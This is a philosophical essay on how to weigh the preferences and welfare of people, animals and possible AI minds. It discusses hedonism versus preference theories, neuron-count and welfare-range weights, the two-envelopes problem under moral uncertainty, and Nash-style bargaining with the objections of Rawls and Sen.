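Carl Shulman complains that purely hedonic theories don't take many of people's concerns as inputs. He would rather keep his memories, knowledge and autonomy than have someone force pleasure drugs on him, and he wants to achieve things in the real world. A hedonist may care about these wishes because frustrating them makes Shulman unhappy, but the drugs would remove that unhappiness. A hedonist could therefore justify forcing them on him, supposedly for his own sake. Shulman concedes that theories which do count such concerns might override them too. But a preference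 theorist would need to find stronger preferences on the other side, whereas a hedonist could override his wishes even if nobody else were affected.

This is a strong argument against counting only pleasure and pain, but it gives little support for counting every preference structure. Shulman's wishes are those of a conscious person who thinks certain things matter. Applying the Golden Rule also requires imagining being someone else, and there may be nothing to imagine in the case of a light switch. Tomasik feels more inclined to care about non-conscious aliens than about companies, and he suggests this may be because he finds it easier to imagine being an alien.

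People can also have preferences about things they never find out about. Suppose a friend leaves you alone with a diary marked "private". A hedonist might say you could read it if you were certain that nobody would ever know and that it wouldn't affect how you behaved. A preference utilitarian can say that reading it is wrong simply because your friend doesn't want you to.

Peter Singer, once a prominent preference utilitarian, has moved towards hedonism. Tomasik reports that Singer explained the change on the podcast *Rationally Speaking*. Singer now believes that only consciously experienced events matter, although he takes hedonic experience to include more than raw pleasure and pain. If he is right, violating a friend's wish doesn't in itself make things worse when the friend never notices.

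Singer's new view makes it harder to explain why it is wrong to kill people painlessly and without their knowledge. Tomasik notes that a preference theory can explain this easily, because the killing frustrates the victims' preference to go on living. A hedonist has to appeal to the happiness the victims would have had, or to the effects on others. Singer's reason also doesn't obviously exclude Vulcans, who have conscious experiences when they reach their goals, but not pleasant ones. To exclude them, he would also have to claim that experience matters only if it feels good or bad.

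### The pig that wants to be tortured

Tomasik gives an example that seems to refute the preference view. A pig's one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured. The desire isn't a mistake or a passing mood, and it grows stronger during the torture. The pig doesn't enjoy the torture at all and is in agony throughout.

A pig that wants to be tortured has a preference of 1 for torture and 0 for no torture. A pig that wanted only to roll in mud would have the same numbers, with mud in place of torture. A planner who added up normalised preferences would give equal weight to torturing the first pig and giving the second its mud. The Golden Rule seems to lead to the same conclusion, if it means giving others whatever they want.

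Hedonists can easily answer this case, and so can Heathwood. Tomasik describes the pig's desire as unfelt, so on Heathwood's theory satisfying it brings no benefit, while the agony presumably involves real aversion. Roelofs's test is less decisive. Under it the agony counts, but so does the desire if the pig consciously sees torture as something to seek, and we would still have to weigh one against the other.

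Tomasik defends the preference view by examining how the pig's preference arises. Suppose the pig's emotional centre sends a signal to stop the torture, but a fault reverses it on the way to the part of the brain that controls motivation. The pig then seeks torture. Tomasik compares decisions to elections among parts of the brain, and he calls this one rigged because most of the pig's brain voted against the torture. He would give most weight to the original votes, so he concludes that the torture should stop.

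He also has a reason to think that any real agony would involve such votes. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant, and their pain doesn't seem very bad to him. This suggests that pain is bad partly because we want it to stop, at least at some low level. If no part of the pig wanted the torture to end, we might doubt that it was suffering. On this view, the example would show a conflict between two of the pig's preferences rather than between a preference and a feeling.

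This defence may save the preference view, but it doesn't help anyone who works only from the structure of preferences. The pig's choices among gambles reflect only the reversed signal, so a planner would have to examine the pig's brain to find the original signal.

Hedonists face their own difficulty with Tomasik's fasting monk. The monk is hungry, and part of him wants to eat, but he believes the fast is worth the discomfort. If we always sided with low-level feelings, we would have to force-feed him whenever the fast hurt more than it pleased him. Most of us would leave him alone, and it seems relevant that he has thought about what he is doing, while the pig presumably hasn't.

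The case would be harder if the pig could reflect as well as Artemis can and still judged that being tortured was worthwhile. Mogensen's distinction between respect and welfare suggests that we shouldn't simply override its judgement, but respecting a decision doesn't oblige anyone to help carry it out. We could let the monk fast without thinking that we should starve him if he asked us to, and we could likewise refuse to torture the pig. A sum of normalised preferences can't capture this difference, because it gives the pig's torture the same score whether we inflict it or merely fail to prevent it.

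## Can complexity or intensity be built into the weights?

A planner who doesn't want a thermostat to count as much as a person can give up anonymity and multiply each agent's normalised utility by a weight:

agent's contribution = weight × normalised utility

Equal say gives every agent a weight of 1. The planner could instead base the weight on the size of the agent's brain, on how intensely the agent can feel, or on how strongly its desires hold its attention. The agent's preferences would still determine which outcomes it favours and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not how much it counts relative to other agents. These weights would not protect Tomasik's pig, because giving the pig a larger weight only raises the score for torturing it.

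### Counting neurons

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering puts the human brain at about 85 billion neurons, a cockroach's at about a million and a bee's at 950,000. A chicken has roughly 220 million. If weight is proportional to neuron count, one person counts for as much as about 390 chickens or 90,000 bees.

The simplest argument for building complexity or intensity into the weights is that larger brains do more of whatever matters. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne reasoned that people can presumably feel much more pleasure and pain than mice, because we have more of the relevant neurons and receptors. The brain's hedonic hotspots, which help generate pleasure, measure about a cubic centimetre in people and a cubic millimetre in rodents. This thousandfold difference is about the same as the difference in total neurons.

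Nick Bostrom discusses a stranger argument, which suggests that experience is proportional to the quantity of hardware. A digital mind runs on thick wires, and someone slides an insulator lengthwise through every wire, so that two thinner circuits now carry the same signals side by side. If this doesn't double the amount of experience, each circuit must have half the original amount. Bostrom thinks the insulator does turn one mind into two, because each circuit could now keep working if the other changed. Tomasik is inclined to agree that the thickness of the wires doesn't matter.

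Neuron counts are also a poor measure of what a brain can do. Researchers who counted distinct behaviours found 59 in honeybee workers, 44 in De Brazza monkeys and 22 in North American moose. Much of a large brain repeats the same circuits or controls a large body. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, so if we weighted animals by neuron count, it would count three times as much as a person. But 98 per cent of those neurons are in its cerebellum. If we leave out the cerebellum, which also holds about four-fifths of a person's neurons, the elephant would count only about 0.3 times as much as a person.

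Even if every part of a brain could suffer, an injury wouldn't affect all of them. Tomasik imagines a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at an ordinary moment. A punch in the face raises the number to 200,000, so it adds only 100,000 insects' worth of suffering, although the brain is a million times the size of an insect's. But if a real insect suffers a tenth of the time, ten minutes of the person's ordinary life contain a million times as much suffering as ten minutes of the insect's. Tomasik says the figures are contrived, but they show that the right weight for an injury may differ from the right weight for a whole life.

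He suggests a rough correction of raising the number of neurons to a power between 0 and 1. A person has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels the person matters at most 100 times as much, which gives a power of 2/5. On that scale, a person counts for about 11 chickens or 96 bees.

Ants collectively outweigh people in both versions. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, and there are about 2.5 million ants for every person, so ants together have about seven times as many neurons as humanity. With Tomasik's power of 2/5, ants get about 15,000 times humanity's weight. People outweigh ants only if the power is above about 1.16, and steeper formulas soon give absurd results. If weight grew exponentially with the number of neurons, a person with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else would outweigh all other people combined.

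Tomasik also takes seriously the arguments against weighting by brain size. Men have slightly larger brains than women on average, and nobody in this debate wants to give men more weight. He also imagines a scientist who moves half of your brain into another body, so that two people wake up. Together they have no more neurons than you had, but they would get two votes, and most people would think they deserve more concern than one person, though perhaps not twice as much. He has considered giving each organism a fixed amount of weight plus an amount for its brain, much as the US Congress represents both states and populations. However, an insect and a bacterium would then count almost equally. He remains undecided, but thinks neither pure equality nor pure proportionality can be right.

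Weights based on neuron counts don't depend on preferences. If Chris grew extra neurons but still made all the same choices, his influence over the domino tower would increase. A planner therefore needs a reason to care about the neurons themselves, and the usual one is that neurons indicate how much an animal can feel.

### From a hen's abilities to her welfare range

The research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to estimate that capacity more directly in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2022. The project covered 11 farmed species and treated neuron counts as too weak to use alone. As Fischer (2023) explains in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, it assumed hedonism, so an animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel.

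No instrument measures this distance, so the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Feelings may represent things as good or bad, provide a common scale for comparing options, or help animals learn. On each theory, animals with more complex thoughts, more complex decisions or a wider range of emotions might also have more intense feelings. The team listed over 100 traits that could indicate such differences, including reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another.

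Reviewers then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. The team combined the results in several models and ran simulations to get a range of estimates. It partly adjusted for how fast each species may experience time, based on how quickly a light can flicker before it looks steady to the animal. Finally, it adjusted for the probability that the species is sentient, meaning it can feel anything at all. In the table, a human's welfare range is 1.

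| Species | Median | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
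| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The median for chickens is about 130 times the weight based on their neuron count, and the median for bees is more than 6,000 times theirs. But the intervals are very wide. The top of the chicken interval is over 400 times the bottom, and the chicken neuron ratio, about 0.0026, is just above the bottom. Some upper figures exceed 1 because the flicker evidence suggests that certain animals may have more experience per second than humans do.

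A median of 0.332 compares how intense feelings can be at one moment. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer. Fischer uses the estimates to compare particular benefits. Suppose that a year in a conventional cage leaves a hen halfway between neutral and the worst she can feel, and a year in a cage-free barn leaves her only a quarter of the way down. Moving her then gains a quarter of the negative half of her range. If all ranges are symmetrical, and a year of full human health is worth the positive half of ours, matching that year would take moving 4 hens with equal ranges, 12 with the project's median, and more than 1,500 with neuron weights.

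It is hard to know how far to trust the medians. The evidence on traits in Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* has many gaps. Researchers seldom show that an animal lacks a trait, and many of the least understood traits are emotional ones, which seem the most relevant. The project lowered its estimates where evidence was missing, so the gaps don't simply bias the results in animals' favour. It also counted traits only as present or absent, although parental care in a chicken differs from that in a person. Fischer finds it implausible that bees have larger welfare ranges than salmon, but he knew no principled way to correct the result, so he kept it. He calls the figures placeholders, which seems right, since there is no independent measurement to check them against.

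### What if pleasure isn't everything?

In a companion piece for Rethink Priorities, Fischer argues that the project's hedonism makes surprisingly little difference to how well chickens do, even though people can have friendships, knowledge and projects that chickens can't. He imagines Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical pain but still has friends, love and knowledge. Those goods don't seem to make Tim's life good for him on balance. Fischer thinks it would be irrational for Tim to accept an extra day of torture just to have one more day of them.

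Suppose Tim's feelings can raise or lower his welfare by up to 50 points, a range of 100. If his other goods can't outweigh the torture, they add fewer than 50 points, and his total range is below 150. But torture might also destroy half of his other goods. The full set could then be worth up to 100 points, doubling the original range. If there are matching evils, such as being violated, the range triples. A chicken with a tenth of our range under hedonism would therefore have at least a thirtieth under a theory that also counts these other goods and evils. To be cautious, Fischer allows that the correction could be tenfold.

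A commenter offered a counterexample in which Sarah can either enter an experience machine and have perfect bliss, or stay outside with a moderately pleasant life and a modest share of other goods. Many people think she should stay outside. Fischer replied that this fits a threefold range. If feelings can add at most 100 points and other goods another 200, then 25 points of pleasure plus half of the other goods (100 points) come to 125, more than the machine's 100.

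But the answer depends on how much Sarah has outside. If she has only 10 points of pleasure and a tenth of the other goods there, staying outside is better only if the full set of other goods is worth more than 900 points, which makes her total range over ten times the range of her feelings. Anyone who is confident that she should stay even then has to reject Fischer's limit. Another commenter complained that Tim's ordinary friendships can't outweigh extraordinary pain, and suggested a case in which he gets frostbite on a polar expedition that he and his oldest friends had trained for years to make.

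The argument also doesn't cover preference theories, because Fischer tests hedonism against a list of objective goods. If welfare is preference satisfaction, a martyr who prefers to be tortured for a cause may be better off for it, however bad it feels. We would also have to compare the martyr's welfare range with a hen's again, and we couldn't do that by measuring what hens can feel.

### Desires that hold the attention

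A planner who wants to weigh desires themselves could look at how strongly they capture attention. A desire is presumably stronger the more it draws attention, or the more effort it takes to attend to something else. Severe pain, for instance, is hard to ignore even with effort. The Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how long farm animals spend in pain, grades pain partly this way. In its scheme, disabling pain continually holds the animal's attention, and excruciating pain can drive it to take reckless risks.

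Grades like these might let us compare a hen with a person without knowing what it is like to be a hen. But they only rank pains, so we still wouldn't know whether one creature's excruciating pain is worse than another's. A very simple animal might have no mild pains, so that any pain it felt would overwhelm it.

To get numbers, we would have to choose between two measures of attention. If we measure the share of an animal's attention that a desire takes up, every animal's maximum is 100 per cent. Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, points out that this wouldn't favour humans in particular. It amounts to range normalisation with attention in place of utility, so even the simplest creature that can attend to anything gets the same range as a human. If we instead measure the total amount of attention, perhaps by how many sensations an animal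 can be aware of at once, humans will probably get more weight. But it isn't obvious that being able to see colours and hear music makes a toothache hurt more.

Weighting by attention is closer to a preference-based approach than weighting by neuron count, since a felt desire is one kind of preference. But it may still give odd results within a single life. A wasp at a picnic can hold a mother's attention more completely than her daughter's education does, although the mother would give up far more for the education. A Vulcan's calm conviction that science matters would get little or no weight.

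### Minds made of different materials

All of these measures rely on similarities between animals. We take a hen's struggling as evidence of pain partly because she shares ancestors and a basic body plan with us. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) ask what we could do if some future minds ran on silicon. They call the material a mind runs on its substrate.

They use animals to show why ranges matter. Suppose an elephant's welfare can run from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10 per cent as badly off as it can be and the ant 50 per cent, the elephant is at −0.09 and the ant at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. If both ranges ran from −1 to 1, the ant would be worse off. To choose the range for an AI system, we would need some observable feature that tracks its feelings. We might use processing power for animals, but the same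 amount in silicon might come with much more feeling, much less, or none.

Fischer and Sebo are cautiously optimistic. They think such comparisons might be possible and are important enough to justify research even if it will probably fail. One of their reasons is that some experts thought we couldn't compare welfare between people or between species, and researchers then developed methods that are good enough for some purposes. This is rather weak evidence, because each extension relied on similarities that remained from the previous one, and a silicon mind may have few of them. Nor can anyone check whether the methods for animals give the right answers.

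A better reason is that we often need only a rough comparison. Someone who can rescue either an elephant or an ant from a burning house doesn't need exact welfare ranges. AI systems might also describe their experiences, which ants can't do. Fischer and Sebo think it is reasonable to distrust such reports at present, but expect that research on making AI systems safe and understandable could later give us some reason to believe the reports. Even then, a truthful report of "the worst pain I can feel" would only place the pain on the speaker's own scale.

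Their remaining reason is that we may be wrong about what welfare is. If welfare consists of satisfied desires rather than feelings, we could observe some of what matters directly, which would help us find out what a machine wants and whether it gets it. But we would still have the problem we had with Chris and Dorothy, whose choices we could also observe. Fischer and Sebo also acknowledge that feelings in different substrates might be of different types, which nobody could compare even in principle.

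### Two chickens or half a million

Nobody knows which weights are right, so a planner might try to average them. Scott Garrabrant showed what can go wrong in an answer to Chris_Leong's question *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* (2019). Suppose you give equal credence to two hypotheses, one that a human and a chicken count the same, and the other that a human counts a million times as much as a chicken.

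| Unit | Value if they count the same | Value if the human counts a million times as much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fixed at 1 | Chicken: 1 | Chicken: 0.000001 | Chicken: about 0.5 |
| Chicken fixed at 1 | Human: 1 | Human: 1,000,000 | Human: about 500,000 |

A human is worth about two chickens if the human is the unit, but about 500,000 if the chicken is. If you can save either one human or 1,000 chickens, the first calculation favours the chickens and the second favours the human, even though your beliefs are the same in both.

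Each hypothesis gives only a ratio between the two animals' values, so to average them we also need to know how a value on one hypothesis compares with a value on the other. Fixing the human at 1 assumes that a human matters equally on both hypotheses and that only the chicken's value is in doubt, while fixing the chicken at 1 assumes the reverse. Multiplying every value on one hypothesis by a million doesn't change which option is best on that hypothesis, just as multiplying Dorothy's utilities by ten changed none of her choices, but it does change the average.

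Tomasik makes this point in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, and concludes that the problem is the same as that of comparing welfare between people, except that the comparison is between moral views. He doesn't object to averaging when only the facts are uncertain. If we had already decided to count the firing of certain neurons but didn't know how many of them elephants have, we could average the possible counts. The problem arises when we are unsure whether those neurons are what we should count.

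We could normalise the two hypotheses the same way we normalised people. Suppose one human and 1,000 chickens are in danger, and each hypothesis scores losing them all as 0 and saving them all as 1. On the first hypothesis, saving the human scores 1/1,001 and saving the chickens scores 1,000/1,001. On the second, these scores are reversed. The two options therefore have the same average score, which makes one human worth 1,000 chickens. But the result depends on which individuals we include. If we include a whole world with three chickens to every person, the same rule makes a human worth about five chickens.

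Rethink Priorities' medians avoid the reversal, because inverting a ratio also inverts its median. Putting a chicken at 0.332 of a human is the same as putting a human at about three chickens, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. But a planner who wants to maximise expected welfare needs a mean, and then has to choose a unit.

### Fixing the human at one

St. Jules thinks we should hold a human's value fixed and use it as the unit. We know how bad suffering is from our own experience, and we wouldn't decide that it mattered less on learning that people have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion. But we don't know how far chickens have the same kind of suffering. He compares finding out that they do to discovering that ice is water. Someone who valued water would learn that there was more of it, not that each drop was worth less. On this view, much of our uncertainty about chickens is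 factual, so we can average over it. A chicken also makes a poor unit because it might have no feelings at all, and we can't express a human's value as a multiple of zero.

Fixing the human's value generally favours animals. Holden Karnofsky considered a similar case in 2018 while thinking about how to divide charitable money. If a chicken is equally likely to matter 1 per cent as much as a human or not at all, its average weight is 0.5 per cent, and helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If we fix the chicken's value instead, the human's value may be astronomical, and helping the people is better.

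St. Jules has a good answer for pain, but he admits that it doesn't settle everything even within a human life. If a pain is equally likely to matter twice as much as a considered wish or half as much, then the pain matters 1.25 times as much on average when we fix the value of the wish, and the wish matters 1.25 times as much when we fix the value of the pain. He also doubts that we can compare the strength of different people's considered preferences at all. His method therefore helps a hedonist much more than someone who works from preferences.

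It also gives different answers depending on who does the calculation. Suppose humans and aliens agree that alien suffering is equally likely to be ten times as bad as ours or a tenth as bad. If we set our own suffering at 1, theirs averages 5.05. If they set theirs at 1, ours averages 5.05, so each side would give priority to the other. St. Jules replies that the two sides have different evidence, since each has felt only its own suffering.

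A defender of equal weights can argue that human judgement influences all these alternatives. People chose to count neurons, which we have in large numbers, and people drew up the list of traits for the welfare ranges. We also have a motive to give small animals small weights, because life would be much harder if we had to worry about every insect we might step on. Our judgement that complex creatures have more at stake may only reflect our own perspective as complex creatures. To a fruit fly, a fatal shock may be as bad as anything can be. The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that all animals have an equal capacity for welfare. If she is right, equal ranges are accurate as well as procedurally fair.

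This is a good reason to be suspicious of weights that happen to suit us, but it isn't evidence that the true weights are equal. People proposed equal weights too, and hens presumably don't think that people and hens have equal claims. If a fly's worst moment is less intense than ours, that remains true even though the fly has never felt anything worse.

Critics sometimes use the choice of unit to dismiss large estimates for animals. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that this problem alone doesn't defeat the case for animal welfare, and recommends working out the consequences under each credible theory separately. Tomasik would do something similar if one view gave a chicken two-thirds of a person's weight and another gave it a tenth. He imagines the views as factions in a parliament that bargain and divide resources between their preferred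 projects, rather than averaging the two weights to get 0.38.

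## Should weight follow bargaining power?

Tomasik's parliament would let rival moral views bargain, and agents with conflicting preferences could do the same. A planner would then not need to choose a normalisation rule or estimate a hen's welfare range. Each agent would accept the best terms it could get, and those terms would determine how much its preferences counted.

Letting weight follow bargaining power appeals to people who find equal weights arbitrary, because those weights depend on which agents and outcomes the planner counts. Tomasik sees why someone might give up on equality and conclude that the only non-arbitrary result is the one the parties would reach by bargaining from whatever they start with.

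Bargaining also depends on what the powerful would accept. Suppose Dorothy can knock down any domino tower. If she puts up with a low one, as range normalisation requires, she loses 0.4 of her scale and gets nothing in return.

### Dividing what cooperation adds

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known theory of such deals in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining, who know each other's preferences. If they fail to agree, each gets some fallback, and the two fallbacks together make up the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point:

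(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is a party's utility under the agreement and *d* is its utility without one.

Suppose two people can share 100 coins if they agree how to divide them, and each one's utility is the number of coins they receive. If neither gets anything without a deal, an even split makes the product of their utilities 50 × 50 = 2,500, the highest possible. A 60–40 split makes it 2,400.

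Now suppose the first person could secure 40 coins alone. An even split would leave that person only 10 coins better off than having no deal, and the other person 50 better off, for a product of 10 × 50 = 500. A 70–30 split leaves each of them 30 better off, which raises the product to 30 × 30 = 900, the highest possible. In effect, the stronger party keeps its 40 coins and the two share the other 60 equally.

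A common extension of Nash's theory drops the assumption of equal skill. It raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying the two gains together. The powers, which we can call bargaining weights, add up to 1. When utility is the number of coins, each party gets its fallback plus its bargaining weight times the coins that cooperation adds. The second party's fallback is 0 throughout this table.

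| First party's fallback | First party's bargaining weight | First party gets | Second party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

A party with a bargaining weight of zero gets nothing beyond its fallback. Any positive number raised to the power of zero is 1, so that party's gain no longer affects the product, and the solution gives the other party as much as possible. If the first party's weight is zero, it keeps its 40 coins but gets none of the other 60. The second party has no fallback, so a weight of zero leaves it with nothing.

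The first party keeps its 40 coins because it can refuse a worse offer. *Bargaining solutions* (2026) states the usual assumption that people reject any proposal that leaves them below their disagreement point, which is safe to assume about people who can walk away.

### Where the weights come from

Multiplying one party's utilities by 1,000 makes every product 1,000 times larger, so the same split still has the largest product. Adding a constant raises the party's utility by the same amount with and without an agreement, so its gain stays the same. This is why Binmore could say that players can't change their bargaining power by changing their utility scale. For the same reason, the split would still be 50–50 if one of the two people felt a thousand times more strongly about coins but took the same gambles.

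Many other formulas would have this property too. Nash derived the product from three conditions:

- The parties don't choose an outcome if another would be better for both.
- If the situation is symmetrical, they gain equally.
- If they would choose an outcome from a large set of options, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains, and uses units that make each party's gain there exactly 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance and otherwise gave the original outcome would have a product above 1. We can therefore enclose the available outcomes in a larger, symmetrical set whose gains also never add up to more than 2. The first two conditions imply that the parties would choose gains of 1 and 1 from this larger set, and the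 third implies that they would still choose them after we removed the extra outcomes.

Nash's solution therefore also maximises a sum of utilities, with each party's utility divided by the amount it gains from the deal. This gain is the spread *s* in the general recipe for normalisation.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the arbitrary scales Nash chose, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The solution therefore gives a point for Jack 2.4 times the weight of a point for Bill, although nobody has judged that Jack cares more about the goods.

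A defender of bargaining can fairly claim to have found weights without comparing anyone's feelings. But we can calculate these weights only after we know the deal, so they can't explain why the deal is good.

The solution also depends on how each party's utility grows. Suppose the second person's first few coins matter most, so that their utility is the square root of the number they get. If neither person has anything to fall back on, they would now split the coins about 67–33 in the first person's favor. Someone who badly needs a little will settle for less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Poor people are probably more likely than rich people to have such needs, so poverty could weaken their bargaining position even if both sides had the same fallback.

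### Two theories of the same bargain

Nash's third condition is open to doubt, because options that nobody chooses may still affect what the parties can reasonably ask for. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with a condition about improved prospects, and the resulting set of four axioms leads to a different solution. Under the replacement condition, if new options let one party do better at every level of utility the other might get, while the other's best possible result stays the same, the first party must not end up worse off.

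To apply their solution, we find the most each party could gain while the other gets no less than its fallback. We then choose the outcome that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain, with that fraction as large as possible. If one person can secure 40 of the 100 coins alone, each could gain at most 60. Each gains half of that, so the split is 70–30 again.

Dividing by the best feasible gain closely resembles range normalisation, with the disagreement point in place of the worst outcome. *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* treats the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and relative utilitarianism as normalised versions of an egalitarian and a utilitarian rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises the parties' rescaled gains, whereas relative utilitarianism maximises their sum.

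The difference matters when the parties can't make equal use of what they are dividing. Suppose two households share 100 litres of water, and the second household's tank holds only 50. If each household's utility is the number of litres it receives, their best gains are 100 and 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give the first household about 67 litres and the second about 33. A rule that maximizes the sum of the rescaled gains counts each litre twice as heavily for the second household, so it would give that household 50 litres, filling its tank. The table shows what the second party gets in this example and in the one with the person whose utility is the square root of the coins.

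| Case | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Sum of rescaled gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, 100 coins | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Tank holds 50, 100 litres | 50 | 33 | 50 |

These disagreements undermine the claim that bargaining avoids arbitrary choices. Two people may reach a deal without any theory, but a planner who wants to know what deal a whole society would reach has to choose a theory. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash tried to support his axioms by deriving a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. But the most influential models of this type, in which the parties take turns making offers, give definite results only for two parties and infinitely divisible goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

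Nalebuff (2019) points out that negotiators can also argue about the theory, since when two ways of looking at a bargain lead to different outcomes, each side will choose the one that favours it. In one negotiation he describes, the two companies could save $5 million because his side's partner, which was 2,000 times larger, could buy ingredients much more cheaply. Splitting the savings in proportion to size would have given the smaller company about $2,500, while an equal split would have given it $2.5 million.

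### Weighing people by what they would pay

Economists often ask how much each person would pay for an outcome, using money as the common unit, instead of modelling a negotiation. Nash's theory supports this in the special case where utility rises roughly in line with money and the parties can pay each other. They will then choose the exchange of goods with the greatest total value in money and use a payment to make their profits equal.

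Weighting preferences by bargaining power is a sensible model of two firms, but it works badly when one person is much richer than the other. Tomasik imagines a billionaire with no empathy who walks past a homeless girl on a cold day. Buying her a coat would not be a Pareto improvement, because he would lose money and get nothing he wanted. It would not be a potential Pareto improvement either, in which the winner could compensate the loser and still come out ahead, because she couldn't repay him. Yet most of us would like him to buy the coat.

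Suppose the girl has $2 and would spend all of it to be warm, while the billionaire would pay $5 for a slightly softer cushion on his yacht. If we weigh their preferences by what they would pay, the cushion counts for more than the warmth. Tomasik thinks it would be unreasonable to say the billionaire gets more utility from an extra $5 spent on his yacht. If both had the same amount of money, the amounts they would pay might partly reflect how much each wanted these things, but here they mostly reflect the difference in wealth.

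Bargaining wouldn't help the girl either. She has nothing to offer, and the billionaire loses nothing by walking on. Without a deal, both stay as they are (the disagreement point), and he would reject any deal that included giving her a coat.

### Threats and fair shares

Some philosophers have used bargaining theory to work out what rules a society should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains that the disagreement point in these theories represents the state of nature, or life without common rules. The available agreements are the possible social contracts. If everyone does better under a contract than without one, and nobody can gain by breaking it alone, everyone has good reason to comply.

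The entry describes Claudia and Laura, who both want a bottle of wine. If their claims add up to more than one bottle, they fight, which is worth −1 to each. Nash's solution gives them half the bottle each. But if Claudia is a better fighter and a fight is worth only −0.2 to her, she gets 90 per cent of the wine without fighting. Nash's original paper excluded cases like this by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent, but a theory of the state of nature can't easily assume this.

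In 1955, Richard Braithwaite became the first philosopher to derive a social contract from Nash's theory. In his example, Luke and Matthew each want all of a limited resource. Nash's solution gives Luke 1/14 and Matthew 13/14.

John Rawls denied that a division could be just merely because it reflected the parties' bargaining power. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a passage in which Rawls rejects distribution according to "threat advantage", political power, wealth or native endowments. Rawls argued that a fair agreement between free and equal people must eliminate the advantages some have accumulated through history, because otherwise old accidents and injustices would shape the rules for everyone born later.

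Amartya Sen made a related objection to Nash's solution in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Workers who would starve without a job may agree to terrible wages, but their agreement doesn't make those wages desirable. In the coin example, let the coins be the value of a day's work, and suppose the employer could make 40 with a machine while the worker has no alternative. The 70–30 split gives each side a gain of 30, which seems fair only if we ignore why the worker has nothing to fall back on.

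Defenders of bargaining can reply that a contract is useless if the strong have no reason to keep it. This is a good reason to consider bargaining power when designing an agreement, since the worker gets nothing from an ideal division that the employer refuses. But it doesn't show that the resulting division is just. A robbery victim may have an excellent reason to hand over her purse, even though the robber isn't entitled to it.

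The philosopher David Gauthier excluded coercion from his social contract because, he argued, people wouldn't agree to bargain otherwise. His restriction rules out Claudia's use of her fists, but it leaves the employer's machine and the billionaire's fortune as sources of bargaining power. People probably do sometimes bargain under coercion, too. If we instead exclude threats because they are unfair, we add a moral judgement that the bargain was supposed to make unnecessary.

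In a lecture, Binmore (2007) explains that people negotiating behind Rawls's veil of ignorance cannot exploit the advantages of a particular role, and each must consider that they might end up last. In *Bargaining and fairness*, he argues that this way of thinking has a natural origin. Animals that share food have in effect agreed to insure one another against hunger, and he traces the human sense of fairness to such arrangements.

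If he is right, equal treatment appeals to people who might one day need each other's help, because it acts as insurance. Insurance gives them much less reason to include someone who could never help them in return.

### Animals, infants and future people

A hen can't bargain with a farmer or refuse to live in the farmer's shed, so she lacks even the protection that a person with zero bargaining weight gets from being able to walk away. As Tomasik warned, she counts only if someone with power cares about her, and the same is true of babies and people not yet born.

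A protector can help a great deal, but how much depends on the protector's own bargaining power. Suppose Ann and a developer are dividing 100 acres, each wants as much land as possible, and Ann will leave a fifth of hers to wild animals. If the two have equal power, Ann gets 50 acres and the animals get 10. If the developer could secure 40 acres without an agreement, Ann gets 30 and the animals get 6, even though they need the land just as much.

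Caring about animals can even weaken Ann's bargaining position. If the developer threatens to poison them, and that would be as bad for her as losing 20 acres, her disagreement point falls to −20. Nash's solution then gives her 40 acres instead of 50, and the animals get 8.

Future people depend on us in the same way, and Tomasik notices a similar imbalance within a single life. Someone may firmly resolve to exercise three times a week, but a month later he is lazy and no longer cares. His present self has all the power, and his past and future selves can't bargain with it. Most of us still think he has some reason to consider at least his future selves.

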